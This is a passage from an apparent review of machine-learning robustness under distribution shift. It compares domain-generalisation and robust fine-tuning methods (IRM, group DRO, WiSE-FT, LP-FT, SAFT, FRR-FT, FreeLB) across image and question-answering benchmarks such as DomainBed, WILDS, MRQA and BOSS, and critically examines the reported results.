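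IRM's results on Colored MNIST are the most informative exception. In this synthetic collection of handwritten digits, the relation between a digit's colour and its label changes from domain to domain, which is the problem IRM addresses. With settings chosen on the test domain, IRM reached 70.2 percent accuracy and standard training 58.5. With settings chosen on the training domains alone, the scores were 51.8 and 52.0. IRM could therefore produce a better model, but selecting by accuracy on the training domains did not find it. On the other six collections, IRM averaged about 1.8 points less than standard training, even with settings chosen on the test domain.

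The test may be too hard for any method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves question why a network trained on photographs should be able to classify cartoons, and note that collecting a few labelled cartoons would be easier. Each collection also has only a handful of domains, which provide little evidence about what stays the same across them.

Later work has tried to explain the poor results and improve on them. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests that the added penalties raise the ordinary training loss, so a method may narrow the gap between domains but lower accuracy on all of them. It minimises the penalty only among models with the lowest ordinary loss, and reports gains on most problems. *Domain Generalisation via Risk Distribution Matching* (2023) instead makes the whole distribution of losses similar across domains, and reports an improvement under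 DomainBed's protocol over methods that compare only average losses. Both results suggest that DomainBed's finding applies to the methods of 2020 rather than to every possible method. Still, the 2025 study of concurrent shifts also found little benefit from complex methods.

### Images and text in one benchmark

DomainBed contains only images. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) has ten datasets with natural shifts, which include wildlife photographs, tissue slides and satellite images as well as online comments, product reviews and computer code. It compares standard training, CORAL, IRM and group DRO on nearly all of them, and is one of the few direct comparisons of the same methods on images and text.

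In CivilComments, a model must recognise toxic comments. The comments are grouped by the demographic identities they mention, and the score is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. All the groups occur in the training data. In the Amazon task, a model classifies the sentiment of product reviews by users who are absent from the training data. The score is the accuracy for the user at the 10th percentile, so a high score requires high accuracy for about 90% of users. The table's other measures also differ by dataset, so scores can be compared only within a row.

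| Dataset | What is new in testing | Standard training | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras | cameras | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Tissue slides | hospital | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Satellite images | years, but not regions | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| CivilComments | proportions of known groups | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| Amazon reviews | users | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
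| Computer code | code repositories | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

Group DRO gained 14 points on CivilComments and nothing on Amazon reviews. Both are text classification tasks, and Koh and colleagues used the same type of language model for both, so a change from images to text cannot explain why it failed on Amazon. The tasks differ in that the test groups were in the training data for CivilComments but not for Amazon. Vision tasks with unseen test domains gave results similar to Amazon's, apart from a small gain for CORAL on wildlife cameras.

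Koh and colleagues attribute the gains from CORAL and IRM on CivilComments to the fact that their code sampled the rare groups more often, not to the methods' penalties. Even group DRO's 70.0 percent is far below standard training's average of 92.2 percent over all comments.

The satellite images show why a group label may not be enough. All the regions were in the training data, and models are scored on their accuracy in the worst region. But standard models' accuracy differed between regions only on images from later years. Group DRO gives more weight to the group with the highest training loss, so if the regions have similar losses during training, it has no gap to correct. Similarly, the training hospital with the highest loss may not resemble the new hospital where the model is tested.

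Koh and colleagues chose settings using separate, unseen domains, such as another set of cameras, so tuning only on familiar data does not explain the failures. Some of the scores are imprecise, however. On tissue slides, the standard deviation between training runs was 6 to 8 points, so the difference between standard training and group DRO is weak evidence that either method is better.

### Six training datasets for question answering

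*MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019) describes the largest test of training on several domains for question answering. This competition supplied 11 of the 15 test sets in Awadalla and colleagues' study. Ten teams trained systems on six datasets: SQuAD, NewsQA, TriviaQA, SearchQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions. The organisers tested the systems on 12 others, including children's stories and transcripts of lectures. Teams had development examples from six of these but did not know what the other six were.

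Every team had the same question-answering data, so differences between the systems come from how the teams used it and which pretrained model they chose. The table gives F1 for some of the systems.

| System | Pretrained model | Six training datasets | 12 unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-Net (winner) | XLNet-Large and ERNIE 2.0 | 84.1 | 72.5 |
| Delphi | XLNet-Large | 82.3 | 70.8 |
| CLER | BERT-Large | 80.2 | 66.1 |
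| Domain-adversarial entry | BERT-Large | 76.8 | 62.2 |
| Organisers' baseline | BERT-Large | 76.3 | 61.8 |
| Organisers' baseline | BERT-Base | 74.7 | 58.5 |

The top three systems all used XLNet, and Fisch and colleagues conclude that the choice of pretrained model had a large effect on the scores in both columns. The domain-adversarial entry was only 0.4 points better than the baseline with the same pretrained model.

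Even this gain is not a sign of effective robustness. A straight line relating scores on the unseen datasets to scores on the training datasets, fitted to the ten other systems, including the baselines, has a slope of about 1.3 and an R² of 0.98. It predicts a score of 62.8 on the unseen datasets for the domain-adversarial entry, which actually scored 62.2. D-Net and Delphi are also within a point of the line. So differences in method and pretrained model mostly changed both scores together, in line with a common trend.

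Lee, Kim and Park (2019) explain the domain-adversarial entry in *Domain-agnostic Question-Answering with Adversarial Training*. Their domain classifier reads BERT's summary vector for the question and passage and guesses which of the six datasets they came from. They do not use gradient reversal. Instead, they alternate between training the classifier and training the question-answering model, which minimises

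L + λ · KL(U ‖ p)

where L is the question-answering loss, p is the classifier's guess, U assigns a probability of 1/6 to each dataset, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. The aim is to make the classifier uncertain, not wrong. If it gives one dataset a probability of 0.5 and the others 0.1 each, the divergence is 0.24. With the λ of 0.01 that worked best, this adds only 0.0024 to the loss, so the domain-adversarial part is a gentle push.

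In the team's own tests with BERT-Base, average F1 on the six unseen development datasets rose from 54.6 to 56.2, but exact match rose by only 0.2 points. F1 rose by 4.6 points on film plots and 3.6 on school textbooks, the datasets with the longest passages, and fell by 0.8 on biomedical questions. Average F1 on the six hidden datasets also rose, by over 2 points, but the development results don't support the paper's claim that the method "consistently improves" the baseline. The paper gives no scores for the training datasets, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from better ordinary performance. The team also tried meta-learning, which treats one training dataset at a time as if it were unseen, and found no improvement. On images, DomainBed's version of meta-learning also did no better than standard training.

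### Which uses of the data helped?

Longpre, Lu and colleagues, the team behind Delphi, tested simpler ways of using several datasets in *An Exploration of Data Augmentation and Sampling Techniques for Domain-Agnostic Question Answering* (2019). They fine-tuned BERT-Base on each of the six training datasets separately, and on all six together. Taking the combined model and fine-tuning it further on one dataset gave higher exact-match scores almost everywhere, including on unseen datasets, than training on that dataset alone.

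SQuAD was the best single training dataset, while models trained only on SearchQA or TriviaQA did poorly on nearly every other dataset. SearchQA is also the largest of the six, so pooling the data would have given it the most influence. Longpre and colleagues limited its share and found a marginal improvement. Fisch and colleagues report that another team found that each development dataset resembled one or two of the training datasets. This suggests that variety helps partly by making it more likely that some of the training data resembles the test data, much as with image models already trained on paintings and sketches.

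Longpre and colleagues also changed how they trained on long passages, which the models read in overlapping windows. Nearly half of the windows in the training data contain no answer, and developers usually discard these in training, even though the model has to deal with them in use. They kept these windows and let the model abstain. With XLNet-Base and windows of 512 tokens, F1 rose from 59.6 to 61.2 on unseen datasets and from 74.9 to 79.2 on the training datasets. The gain was larger in-distribution, so it is not evidence of greater effective robustness.

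Adding paraphrases to the training data lowered XLNet-Large's average F1 on the unseen datasets from 68.1 to between 65.6 and 67.5. The team made the paraphrases by translating questions and passages into German and back, and tried 12 ways of adding them. The least harmful way raised F1 on the training datasets by 0.4 points but lowered it on the unseen ones by 0.5. Focusing the paraphrasing on the questions that were hardest for the model gave some of the worst results. Delphi therefore used no paraphrases.

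### Delphi on Reddit and Amazon

Miller and colleagues also ran systems from the competition on their four SQuAD-style test sets, where only the source of the passages changes. On Reddit posts and Amazon reviews, where SQuAD models lose the most, Delphi scored higher than any model trained only on SQuAD, but still well below people. It was also well above the line for those models, so its effective robustness was clearly positive.

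Many of the other systems from the competition showed little or no added robustness, although they had also trained on several datasets. More varied data alone therefore does not explain Delphi's result. Delphi also used XLNet-Large, balanced its datasets differently, and could abstain, and no experiment separates the effects of these differences on these two test sets. XLNet does not obviously explain the result, because XLNet models trained only on SQuAD fell on both sides of the line on Amazon reviews.

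SQuAD is the in-distribution test for the line, but it is only one of Delphi's six training sources. The other five include web snippets and real search queries, which may be closer to informal writing than Wikipedia is. Delphi may therefore sit above the line partly because it was trained on more relevant text. That is still useful to a developer, but it doesn't mean the model would do equally well on any new source.

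A more direct approach is to train on labelled examples from the target domain. Fisch and colleagues fine-tuned their BERT-Large baseline separately on the development examples of each of six test datasets, using between 674 and 2,948 examples per dataset. Average F1 rose by 4.6 points, while the domain-adversarial entry had gained 0.5 on the same test sets. Even then, the baseline caught up with D-Net on only one of the six datasets.

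## Do methods that protect the pretrained model do better?

Most of the methods so far try to add robustness during fine-tuning. Another approach is to train the model on the task while changing it as little as possible, on the theory that a large pretrained model is already fairly robust and fine-tuning removes some of this robustness. This works well for the image-caption model CLIP, but for language models there is less evidence and the gains are smaller.

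### What fine-tuning takes away

CLIP can classify a photograph without being trained on the task, by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picking the closest match. Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2025) report in *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* that standard fine-tuning on ImageNet raised CLIP's accuracy from 68.3 to 81.3 percent on ImageNet and from 61.9 to 71.2 percent on ImageNetV2. Accuracy fell from 77.7 to 66.1 percent on the paintings and other renditions of ImageNet-R, by 12 points on the hard photographs of ImageNet-A, and by about 2 points on sketches and on ObjectNet.

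Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at other tasks. In *SAFT*, Nguyen, Uhlich and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned CLIP on 16 ImageNet photographs per category and tested it on ten other image datasets. Average accuracy fell from 64.9 to 61.7 percent, and accuracy on satellite images fell from 46.5 to 34.8 percent.

Awadalla and colleagues found a similar trend in question answering. They fine-tuned GPT models, including GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo, to write out the answers to SQuAD questions. As the number of training examples rose from 16 to 1,024, the models' SQuAD scores improved but their average effective robustness fell.

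As a GPT model's SQuAD score rises with more examples, its effective robustness can fall even when its OOD score also rises, because the OOD score rises by less than the ordinary trend predicts. The GPT result is evidence that task training makes a model more specialised, but it doesn't show that developers should use less of it.

This result may also depend on the choice of models. GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo were more robust than the other few-shot models trained to generate answers, but they were also larger, so Awadalla and colleagues could not separate the effect of size from that of design.

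### Does needing fewer examples make a language model more robust?

If training on a task erodes robustness, a model that needs fewer examples to reach a given score should keep more of its robustness. Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, using 14 datasets covering natural language inference, sentiment and extractive question answering. They trained each model on subsets of different sizes and interpolated between the results to compare OOD scores at equal ID scores.

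The study tested three changes that each reduced the number of examples a model needed. One was prompt-based fine-tuning, which rewrites a task as filling in a blank so that BERT can use what it learned in pretraining. The other two were using larger BERT models and pretraining RoBERTa on more text. The table shows how average effective robustness changed with each.

| Change | Language inference | Sentiment | Extractive question answering |
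|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-based fine-tuning | higher, with few examples | higher, with few examples | not tested |
| Larger model | about the same | higher | about the same |
| More pretraining text | higher | higher | about the same |

The advantage of prompt-based fine-tuning disappeared at about 1,000 training examples for inference and 130 for sentiment. Liu and colleagues did not try it on question answering because models like BERT, which fill in masked words, are poorly suited to producing answers this way.

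Question answering benefited least. Neither a larger model nor a hundred times more pretraining text changed average robustness much, although the extra text helped on BioASQ's medical questions. The largest pretraining set had only a billion tokens, fewer than BERT's pretraining data, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of much larger collections.

The zero-shot results are harder to reconcile with the idea that task training erodes robustness. For inference and sentiment, models with no task training were on or below the trend for models with prompt-based fine-tuning. But in an earlier study of question answering by Awadalla and colleagues, zero-shot models were well above the trend for fine-tuned ones. The two studies used different tasks and mostly different models, so it is unclear which difference explains the conflicting results.

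Individual pairs of datasets could also show the opposite of the average trend. Larger models did better on sentiment overall, but when Liu and colleagues trained them on single sentences and tested them on full film reviews, effective robustness fell as size increased. The larger models had higher ID scores but were no better at handling longer texts.

### Averaging with the pretrained model

WiSE-FT fine-tunes a model in the ordinary way and then moves it part of the way back. If θ₀ stands for the pretrained weights and θ₁ for the fine-tuned ones, the final weights are

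θ = (1 − a) θ₀ + a θ₁

where a is between 0 and 1. A weight that was 0.2 before fine-tuning and 0.6 after it becomes 0.4 when a is 0.5. The result is a single model that costs no more to run than the original, unlike an ensemble, which runs several models and averages their outputs.

*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) reports that WiSE-FT consistently improves accuracy under distribution shift with no loss on the original data. Nguyen and colleagues compared it with other methods after fine-tuning CLIP on 16 images per ImageNet category. The last column of the table averages accuracy on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and sketches. LoRA trains a small set of added parameters, and SAFT is Nguyen and colleagues' own method. (The published average for LoRA is 60.5, but its four scores average 60.0.)

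| Method | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Average of four shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 66.7 | 60.8 | 57.2 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 71.6 | 63.6 | 56.2 |
| LP-FT | 71.7 | 62.7 | 54.1 |
| WiSE-FT | 73.9 | 66.7 | 60.6 |
| LoRA | 72.7 | 65.6 | 60.0 |
| SAFT | 72.7 | 65.8 | 61.3 |

WiSE-FT did better in every column than both standard fine-tuning and CLIP without fine-tuning. Compared with standard fine-tuning, it gained 2.4 points on ImageNet and 4.5 on the four shifts. On ImageNetV2, the plain dataset shift, it gained only 3.1 points, not much more than on ImageNet itself. Most of the added robustness was therefore on renditions, sketches and hard photographs.

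In question answering, WiSE-FT has no pretrained version of the start and end vectors to average with, because these vectors, which a BERT model uses to select an answer, don't exist before fine-tuning. Averaging only the other weights would pair the two vectors with features they were not trained on.

Singh and colleagues had the same problem with the image model MSN. To work around it, they trained only a new final layer, then fine-tuned the whole model from there, and averaged the two resulting models. This workaround could also be applied to a span-selecting language model, but it lowered MSN's OOD accuracy on both the ImageNet shifts and the wildlife cameras.

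A model that generates its answer as text avoids the problem, because it keeps its pretrained output layer and every fine-tuned weight has a pretrained counterpart. This is an inference from how the methods work, since none of these studies ran WiSE-FT on question answering. It fits Awadalla and colleagues' suggestion that models fine-tuned to generate answers keep some of their zero-shot robustness.

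However, fine-tuned language models may have less lost robustness to recover than CLIP. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, the language model T5-large scored only 27.4 F1 on SQuAD before fine-tuning, and averaged 20.5 on three other question-answering datasets. Fine-tuning raised that average to 50.9, whereas it lowered CLIP's average on shifted images. Moving T5 back towards its pretrained weights could therefore undo some of the improvement. But a weak starting point doesn't rule out a gain, since WiSE-FT improved CLIP's results on wildlife camera images even though CLIP did very badly on them without fine-tuning.

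### Training the new layer first

LP-FT (linear probing then fine-tuning) trains the new final layer, or head, before the rest of the model. It does this because a random head makes large errors at the start, and full fine-tuning corrects them by changing the pretrained features as well as the head.

For example, suppose a model's score is v·h, where h is the vector of features for an input and v is the head. With squared error and a target of 1, the gradient with respect to the features is 2(v·h − 1)v. If a random head gives a score of −0.5 and a trained head with the same norm gives 0.9, the errors are 1.5 and 0.1, so the initial gradient is 15 times smaller with the trained head.

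In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022), full fine-tuning averaged 59.3 percent accuracy on ten out-of-distribution image datasets. Training only the head averaged 66.2 percent, and LP-FT, which trains the head first and then the whole model, averaged 68.9 percent. Head-only training beat full fine-tuning on every dataset except CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which both closely resemble the fine-tuning data. On ImageNetV2, it scored 69.7 percent and full fine-tuning scored 71.5 percent. LP-FT did at least as well as both other methods on all ten datasets.

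Later comparisons of LP-FT have had mixed results. With the full ImageNet training set, Suzuki and colleagues found that it raised CLIP's average OOD accuracy from 54.9 to 60.3 percent. It clearly improved accuracy on one dataset shift, ObjectNet, where it gained 4.9 points over standard fine-tuning while ImageNet accuracy rose by only 0.4. But in Nguyen and colleagues' test with 16 images per category, LP-FT was 2.1 points worse than standard fine-tuning. The number of images may explain this, but so may a difference in the classification head. The parameter counts suggest that LP-FT trained a new head in this test, while standard fine-tuning kept CLIP's text encoder.

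LP-FT is easy to apply to extractive question answering because it needs no zero-shot version of the head, but it does need pretrained features that are already useful for the task. Nguyen and colleagues tested this in language, on recognising names of people, places and organisations. DeBERTa, a model similar to BERT, scored 42.1 F1 on OOD data with only a new head trained and 54.6 with full fine-tuning. Its ID scores were 52.9 and 79.4, respectively. In vision, head-only training had beaten full fine-tuning on most OOD datasets, but here it was far behind.

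Nguyen and colleagues then used this trained head as the starting point for LoRA and SAFT, much as LP-FT does for full fine-tuning. Both reached about 56.5 F1 on OOD data, 2 points above standard fine-tuning. No experiment separates the effect of the trained head from that of updating few parameters, so some of the gain may come from the head.

### Model soups and barriers between models

A model soup averages the weights of several models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model:

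θ = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₖ) / k

The models in a soup might differ in learning rate or in the order of the training data. Like WiSE-FT, a soup works only if the average of good weights is also good, which isn't always true of neural networks. For example, a network that should return its input x, and computes u·v·x, is correct with u = v = 1 and also with u = v = −1. Averaging these weights gives u = v = 0, so the averaged network always returns 0.

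A rise in loss on the straight path between two models is called a barrier. In image classification, models fine-tuned from the same starting point usually stay close enough to avoid barriers. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned text classifiers from the same starting point on MNLI, QQP (whether two questions mean the same thing) and CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical), and found large barriers between some pairs of models. Researchers had presumed that such models would avoid barriers in transfer learning generally.

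The models formed distinct clusters on each task, with barriers between clusters but not within them. On diagnostic datasets, the clusters corresponded to different strategies for generalising. Two training runs on the same data can therefore produce models that handle unfamiliar examples differently and can't simply be averaged.

This makes soups riskier for text than for images, though a developer can detect a bad soup by testing it on ordinary held-out data. More seriously, if only models with the same strategy mix well, and that strategy is a shortcut such as matching words, even a successful soup will probably preserve the shortcut. Averaging the models' outputs instead would avoid barriers and could combine different strategies, but it would require running every model.

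Juneja and colleagues studied pairs of fine-tuned classifiers, so their result does not show whether a barrier separates a fine-tuned language model from its pretrained version, which is what matters for WiSE-FT. Their result also does not cover question answering. A similar problem may occur in vision when fine-tuning changes a model more than usual. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) suggests that its method may move weights out of the low-loss region that most fine-tuned models share with the pretrained one. To get around averaging, it also tries training a model to match the outputs of a WiSE-FT model.

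### Changing only a few parameters

SAFT protects the pretrained model by freezing nearly all of it. Nguyen and colleagues tested it, like LoRA, on both CLIP and question answering. Before training, SAFT computes the gradient of the loss for every parameter and averages it over the training examples. It then updates only the parameters whose averages are largest in absolute value, by default 0.1 percent of the model.

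Squaring gradients before averaging them can change which parameters a method selects. Suppose parameter p has gradients of +3 and −3 on two examples, while parameter q has +1 on both. The averages are 0 and 1, so SAFT selects q, which both examples would move in the same direction. An older measure averages the squared gradients, which gives 9 and 1, so it selects p.

On CLIP, SAFT averaged 61.3 percent accuracy on the four ImageNet shifts, and selecting parameters by squared gradients gave 61.0. Updating a random 0.1 percent of the parameters gave 58.4, still above the 56.2 of standard fine-tuning. A little under half of SAFT's advantage seems to come from updating few parameters, and the rest from choosing them well. The random version's robustness came with lower ImageNet accuracy, 68.8 percent compared with 71.6.

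Nguyen and colleagues also tested SAFT on five language tasks from the BOSS benchmark, which gives each task one training dataset and three OOD datasets. They used DeBERTa for named entity recognition and T5-large for the other four tasks. They report F1 for named entity recognition and question answering, and accuracy for the other three.

| Task | ID, standard fine-tuning | OOD, standard fine-tuning | OOD, LoRA at its best | OOD, SAFT at its best | OOD, SAFT at 0.1% |
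|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising names | 79.4 | 54.6 | 56.6 | 56.5 | 56.2 |
| Sentiment | 91.2 | 56.1 | 57.7 | 58.3 | 58.3 |
| Toxic comments | 85.4 | 65.2 | 64.8 | 66.7 | 64.9 |
| Language inference | 89.3 | 46.2 | 46.8 | 48.2 | 47.0 |
| Question answering | 93.4 | 50.9 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 51.5 |

The paper's main results are in the "at its best" columns. Nguyen and colleagues tried three sparsity levels for each task and presented the one with the highest OOD average. A developer would need labelled OOD data to choose this way. LoRA had the same advantage, so its comparison with SAFT is fair, but standard fine-tuning had only one setting.

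With the default of 0.1 percent, SAFT's average gain over standard fine-tuning across the five tasks falls from 1.8 points to 1.0. The gain on question answering falls from 1.55 to 0.66 F1, and on toxic comments SAFT does slightly worse than standard fine-tuning. The paper's claim that SAFT "consistently outperforms" standard fine-tuning on OOD data therefore depends on the percentage chosen.

Some of the averages also combine gains and losses. On language inference, SAFT at its best gained 18.7 points on contracts but lost 6.9 and 5.8 points on the other two OOD datasets and 2.6 points in-distribution.

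The question-answering gains are more even. At its best, SAFT gained 0.4 F1 on adversarial questions, 2.3 on the news articles of NewsQA and 2.0 on SearchQA, while its SQuAD score barely changed. Higher in-distribution performance therefore cannot explain these gains, and SAFT probably added a little effective robustness. Gains this small are compatible with Awadalla and colleagues' null result for LoRA and similar methods.

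A larger model, T5-3B, gave less consistent results. SAFT raised the OOD average on question answering from 49.7 to 51.4 F1 when it updated 0.005 percent of the parameters, but lowered it to 48.5 at the default of 0.1 percent. The drop came from SearchQA, which was already a doubtful test of robustness. On the other two datasets, SAFT did about a point better than standard fine-tuning at both settings.

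Nguyen and colleagues offer a theoretical argument for updating few parameters. They show that error on new ID data exceeds training error by at most a quantity of the order of

√(d · log r / N)

where d is the number of trainable parameters, r the number of values each can take, and N the number of training examples. Cutting d by a factor of 1,000 makes this about 32 times smaller. But even with 0.025 percent of T5-large's parameters at 16-bit precision and MNLI's full training set of about 393,000 examples, the expression is about 2.3, and an error rate can't exceed 1. The bound also covers only ID data, so the case for SAFT's robustness rests on the experiments.

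### Keeping the outputs or features in place

Recent work on CLIP adds a penalty to fine-tuning for moving away from the pretrained model. The methods differ in what they hold in place. Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, argue that it should be the model's outputs on unfamiliar inputs. Their method, FRR-FT, minimises

L + λ₁ · |f(x̃) − f₀(x̃)|² + λ₂ · KL(f(x) ‖ f(x̃))

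averaged over the training images. L is the ordinary loss, f is the model in training, f₀ is the pretrained model, and x̃ is a randomly altered copy of image x. The λ₁ term keeps the outputs on altered images close to those of the pretrained model. The λ₂ term penalises any difference between the outputs on an image and its altered copy. The table shows accuracy after fine-tuning a medium-sized version of CLIP on ImageNet.

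| Method | What it keeps close to the pretrained model | ImageNet | OOD average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | everything | 68.3 | 59.4 |
| Standard fine-tuning | nothing | 81.3 | 54.1 |
| L2-SP | weights | 75.5 | 62.4 |
| LDIFS | image features | 81.4 | 60.5 |
| FRR-FT | outputs on altered images | 83.3 | 63.0 |

L2-SP preserved robustness but scored nearly 6 points lower on ImageNet than standard fine-tuning, while FRR-FT improved both scores. FRR-FT was also the only method to beat the unmodified model on OOD data when Yuan and colleagues used a ResNet-50 version of CLIP.

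Keeping a model's weights close to their pretrained values is not enough by itself to make it robust, because a small change in the wrong weights can greatly reduce accuracy. Chopra and colleagues measured how far each method moved CLIP's weights, relative to their original size. Standard fine-tuning moved them by 0.38 and WiSE-FT by only 0.08. Methods that moved the weights further tended to have lower zero-shot accuracy (correlation −0.82). But the adversarial method PMG-AFT moved the weights by 0.13 and still did much worse than standard fine-tuning on ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-R.

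Suzuki and colleagues' method, DiVE, allows CLIP's features to move during fine-tuning but encourages them all to shift by the same vector. It subtracts the pretrained model's feature vector from the new one for each of a set of reference images and captions, and penalises differences between the results. If every vector shifts by the same amount m, images that were similar before fine-tuning remain similar, because (p + m) − (q + m) = p − q. DiVE averaged 63.2 percent on five ImageNet shifts, compared with 60.7 for SnD, which penalises any movement of the image features.

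Some gains from such methods don't come from preserving what the pretrained model knew. In Yuan and colleagues' tests on wildlife photographs from new cameras, CLIP was only 15.2 percent accurate without fine-tuning, but FRR-FT reached an OOD accuracy of 78.3 percent, compared with 64.1 percent for standard fine-tuning. Because CLIP was usually wrong, keeping outputs close to its own can't have preserved many correct answers. FRR-FT also raised ID accuracy by 11.5 points, and the simple penalty on weights raised it by 6.2. Standard fine-tuning was therefore probably overfitting, and most of the OOD gain came with better ID accuracy.

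Yuan et al., Suzuki et al., and Chopra et al. tested their methods only on CLIP. Penalties that keep weights or features close to their pretrained values would be easy to try on text, because they don't require a pretrained head and so would work with a span-selecting model. Penalties that keep outputs close to the pretrained model's have the same problem as WiSE-FT, because a new span-selection layer has no pretrained outputs to match.

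The λ₂ term in FRR-FT has nearly the same form as the penalty in R3F, a language method that compares outputs with and without noise on the embeddings. On a smaller version of CLIP, the λ₂ term alone raised OOD accuracy from 45.4 to 48.5 percent, while R3F gave no noticeable gain on question answering. This may be because rotating or recolouring a photograph produces something like the variety found in real images, whereas R3F's tiny noise does not reproduce the differences between kinds of text, such as encyclopedia articles and product reviews.

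These experiments also leave out two ways of adapting current large language models that might preserve more of the pretrained model: averaging the weights of such models, and reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its own answers instead of on reference answers. Neither the CLIP results nor SAFT's small gains on T5 show whether either method would improve robustness to text from a new source.

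## Is question answering the reason, or is it the kind of shift?

Awadalla and colleagues suggest that FreeLB and R3F may have failed in their test because it covered only question answering. The methods may instead have failed because they guard against small changes to each training text, which have little in common with a change of source. A third possibility is that pretraining on large amounts of text already supplies most of the robustness the methods would add. Experiments can partly separate these explanations because they predict different results.

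### Five language tasks with hard shifts

If question answering is the obstacle, the same methods should do better on other language tasks. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested five methods on BOSS, their benchmark of 20 datasets for five tasks.

| Task | Training data and ID test | OOD tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Amazon reviews | DynaSent (written to fool models), SemEval (tweets), SST (film reviews) |
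| Toxic comments | Civil Comments | AdvCivil (automatic attacks), Implicit Hate (tweets), ToxiGen (synthetic) |
| Language inference | MNLI | ANLI (written to fool models), ContractNLI (contracts), WANLI (synthetic) |
| Recognising names | Few-NERD (Wikipedia) | CoNLL (Reuters news), E-NER (legal texts), WNUT (social media) |
| Extractive question answering | SQuAD | AdvQA (written to fool models), NewsQA (CNN), SearchQA (web snippets) |

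Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier studies mostly used shifts that were too easy. To find harder ones, they took a large and varied training dataset for each task and looked for test sets from other sources whose texts differ in meaning from the training texts. They measured this difference with SimCSE, a model that turns texts into vectors and compares them. They then trained a model on the training dataset and kept the test sets on which its score fell most.

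For question answering, this procedure ruled out HotpotQA and TriviaQA, which, like SQuAD, are based on Wikipedia, and NaturalQuestions, whose passages are too similar to SQuAD's. It also ruled out Miller and colleagues' test sets, because the model still scored 89.0 F1 on them, compared with 93.1 on SQuAD. AdvQA stayed in, although its similarity to SQuAD was 96.3 out of 100, because people had written its questions to expose the weaknesses of SQuAD models.

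BOSS therefore lacks the cleanest dataset shift available for question answering and includes SearchQA, a doubtful test of robustness. It is good for comparing tasks, but six of its 15 OOD sets are adversarial or synthetic, so an average over its datasets does not measure only robustness to natural shifts.

### Five methods against standard fine-tuning

Besides FreeLB, the five methods include EDA, which makes extra training examples by replacing, inserting, swapping or deleting a few words. Label smoothing lowers the target probability of the correct label from 1 to, say, 0.9, which discourages overconfidence. The ensemble method trains the main model together with a weaker one that learns shortcuts, so that the main model is less likely to learn them.

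Focal loss, the fifth method, multiplies the loss on each example by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the model's probability for the correct label and γ is a constant. If γ is 2, an example with p = 0.9 keeps 1 percent of its ordinary loss, while one with p = 0.5 keeps 25 percent. Training therefore concentrates on examples that the model predicts poorly.

The table shows the average score on each task's three OOD sets with standard fine-tuning, then the change in points with each method. A dash means the method does not apply to the task, except for EDA on toxic comments. Those scores are omitted because all four in the paper match the baseline's to the second decimal, which is probably a mistake.

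| Task | Standard fine-tuning | FreeLB | EDA | Focal loss | Label smoothing | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 57.5 | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.2 | −0.9 | −4.1 |
| Toxic comments | 63.4 | +1.2 | – | −0.8 | −0.5 | −5.6 |
| Language inference | 45.5 | +1.4 | −3.1 | +0.8 | +0.7 | −21.9 |
| Recognising names | 54.2 | +0.9 | – | −1.8 | +0.5 | – |
| Question answering | 50.8 | +1.1 | – | −0.6 | −1.0 | – |

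FreeLB did best, improving results on 9 of the 15 OOD sets, with an average gain of about 0.9 points. Its gain on question answering was the third-largest of the five tasks, and it failed completely only on sentiment. Yuan and colleagues conclude that none of the methods improves significantly on standard fine-tuning.

The results behind these averages vary a good deal between datasets. On inference, nearly all of FreeLB's gain came from contracts (+3.9). On names, it gained more than 2 points on legal texts and on social media but lost 2.4 on Reuters news. The paper gives one score per dataset and doesn't estimate how much that score varies between training runs, so a one-point difference in an average of three scores is weak evidence of a real effect.

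The ensemble results look like failed training rather than a trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness. The method's accuracy on Amazon reviews, its own training source, fell from 90.9 to 50.7 percent. The results are therefore little evidence of whether a well-tuned ensemble would help.

The table probably compares large models, although the paper describes them as base-size. The baseline scores are identical to those the paper gives elsewhere for T5-large and DeBERTa-large. If only the baseline were large, the comparison would be unfair to the five methods, but the scores suggest that their models were large too. With FreeLB, focal loss or label smoothing, the T5 model scored between 89.2 and 89.8 percent on MNLI. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *GLUE-X*, measured 86.6 percent for T5-base on the same task and 88.8 percent for T5-large.

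GLUE-X is another OOD benchmark for language tasks. It didn't include adversarial training, but Yang and colleagues compared three ways to fine-tune RoBERTa-base on MNLI. LP-FT did slightly better on OOD data than standard fine-tuning, so its advantage in vision carried over. Training only the final layer did worse on both ID and OOD data, although in vision it had often beaten full fine-tuning under large shifts. Yang and colleagues suggest that language tasks are too complex for a model with frozen features.

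### How ID and OOD scores move together

Before crediting FreeLB with its gain of 1.1 points on question answering, one has to ask what its higher SQuAD score would have brought anyway. Yuan and colleagues provide some of the necessary information. They varied the size of the models, the length of training, the number of examples and the number of trainable parameters, and plotted OOD scores against ID scores. The curves had three typical shapes:

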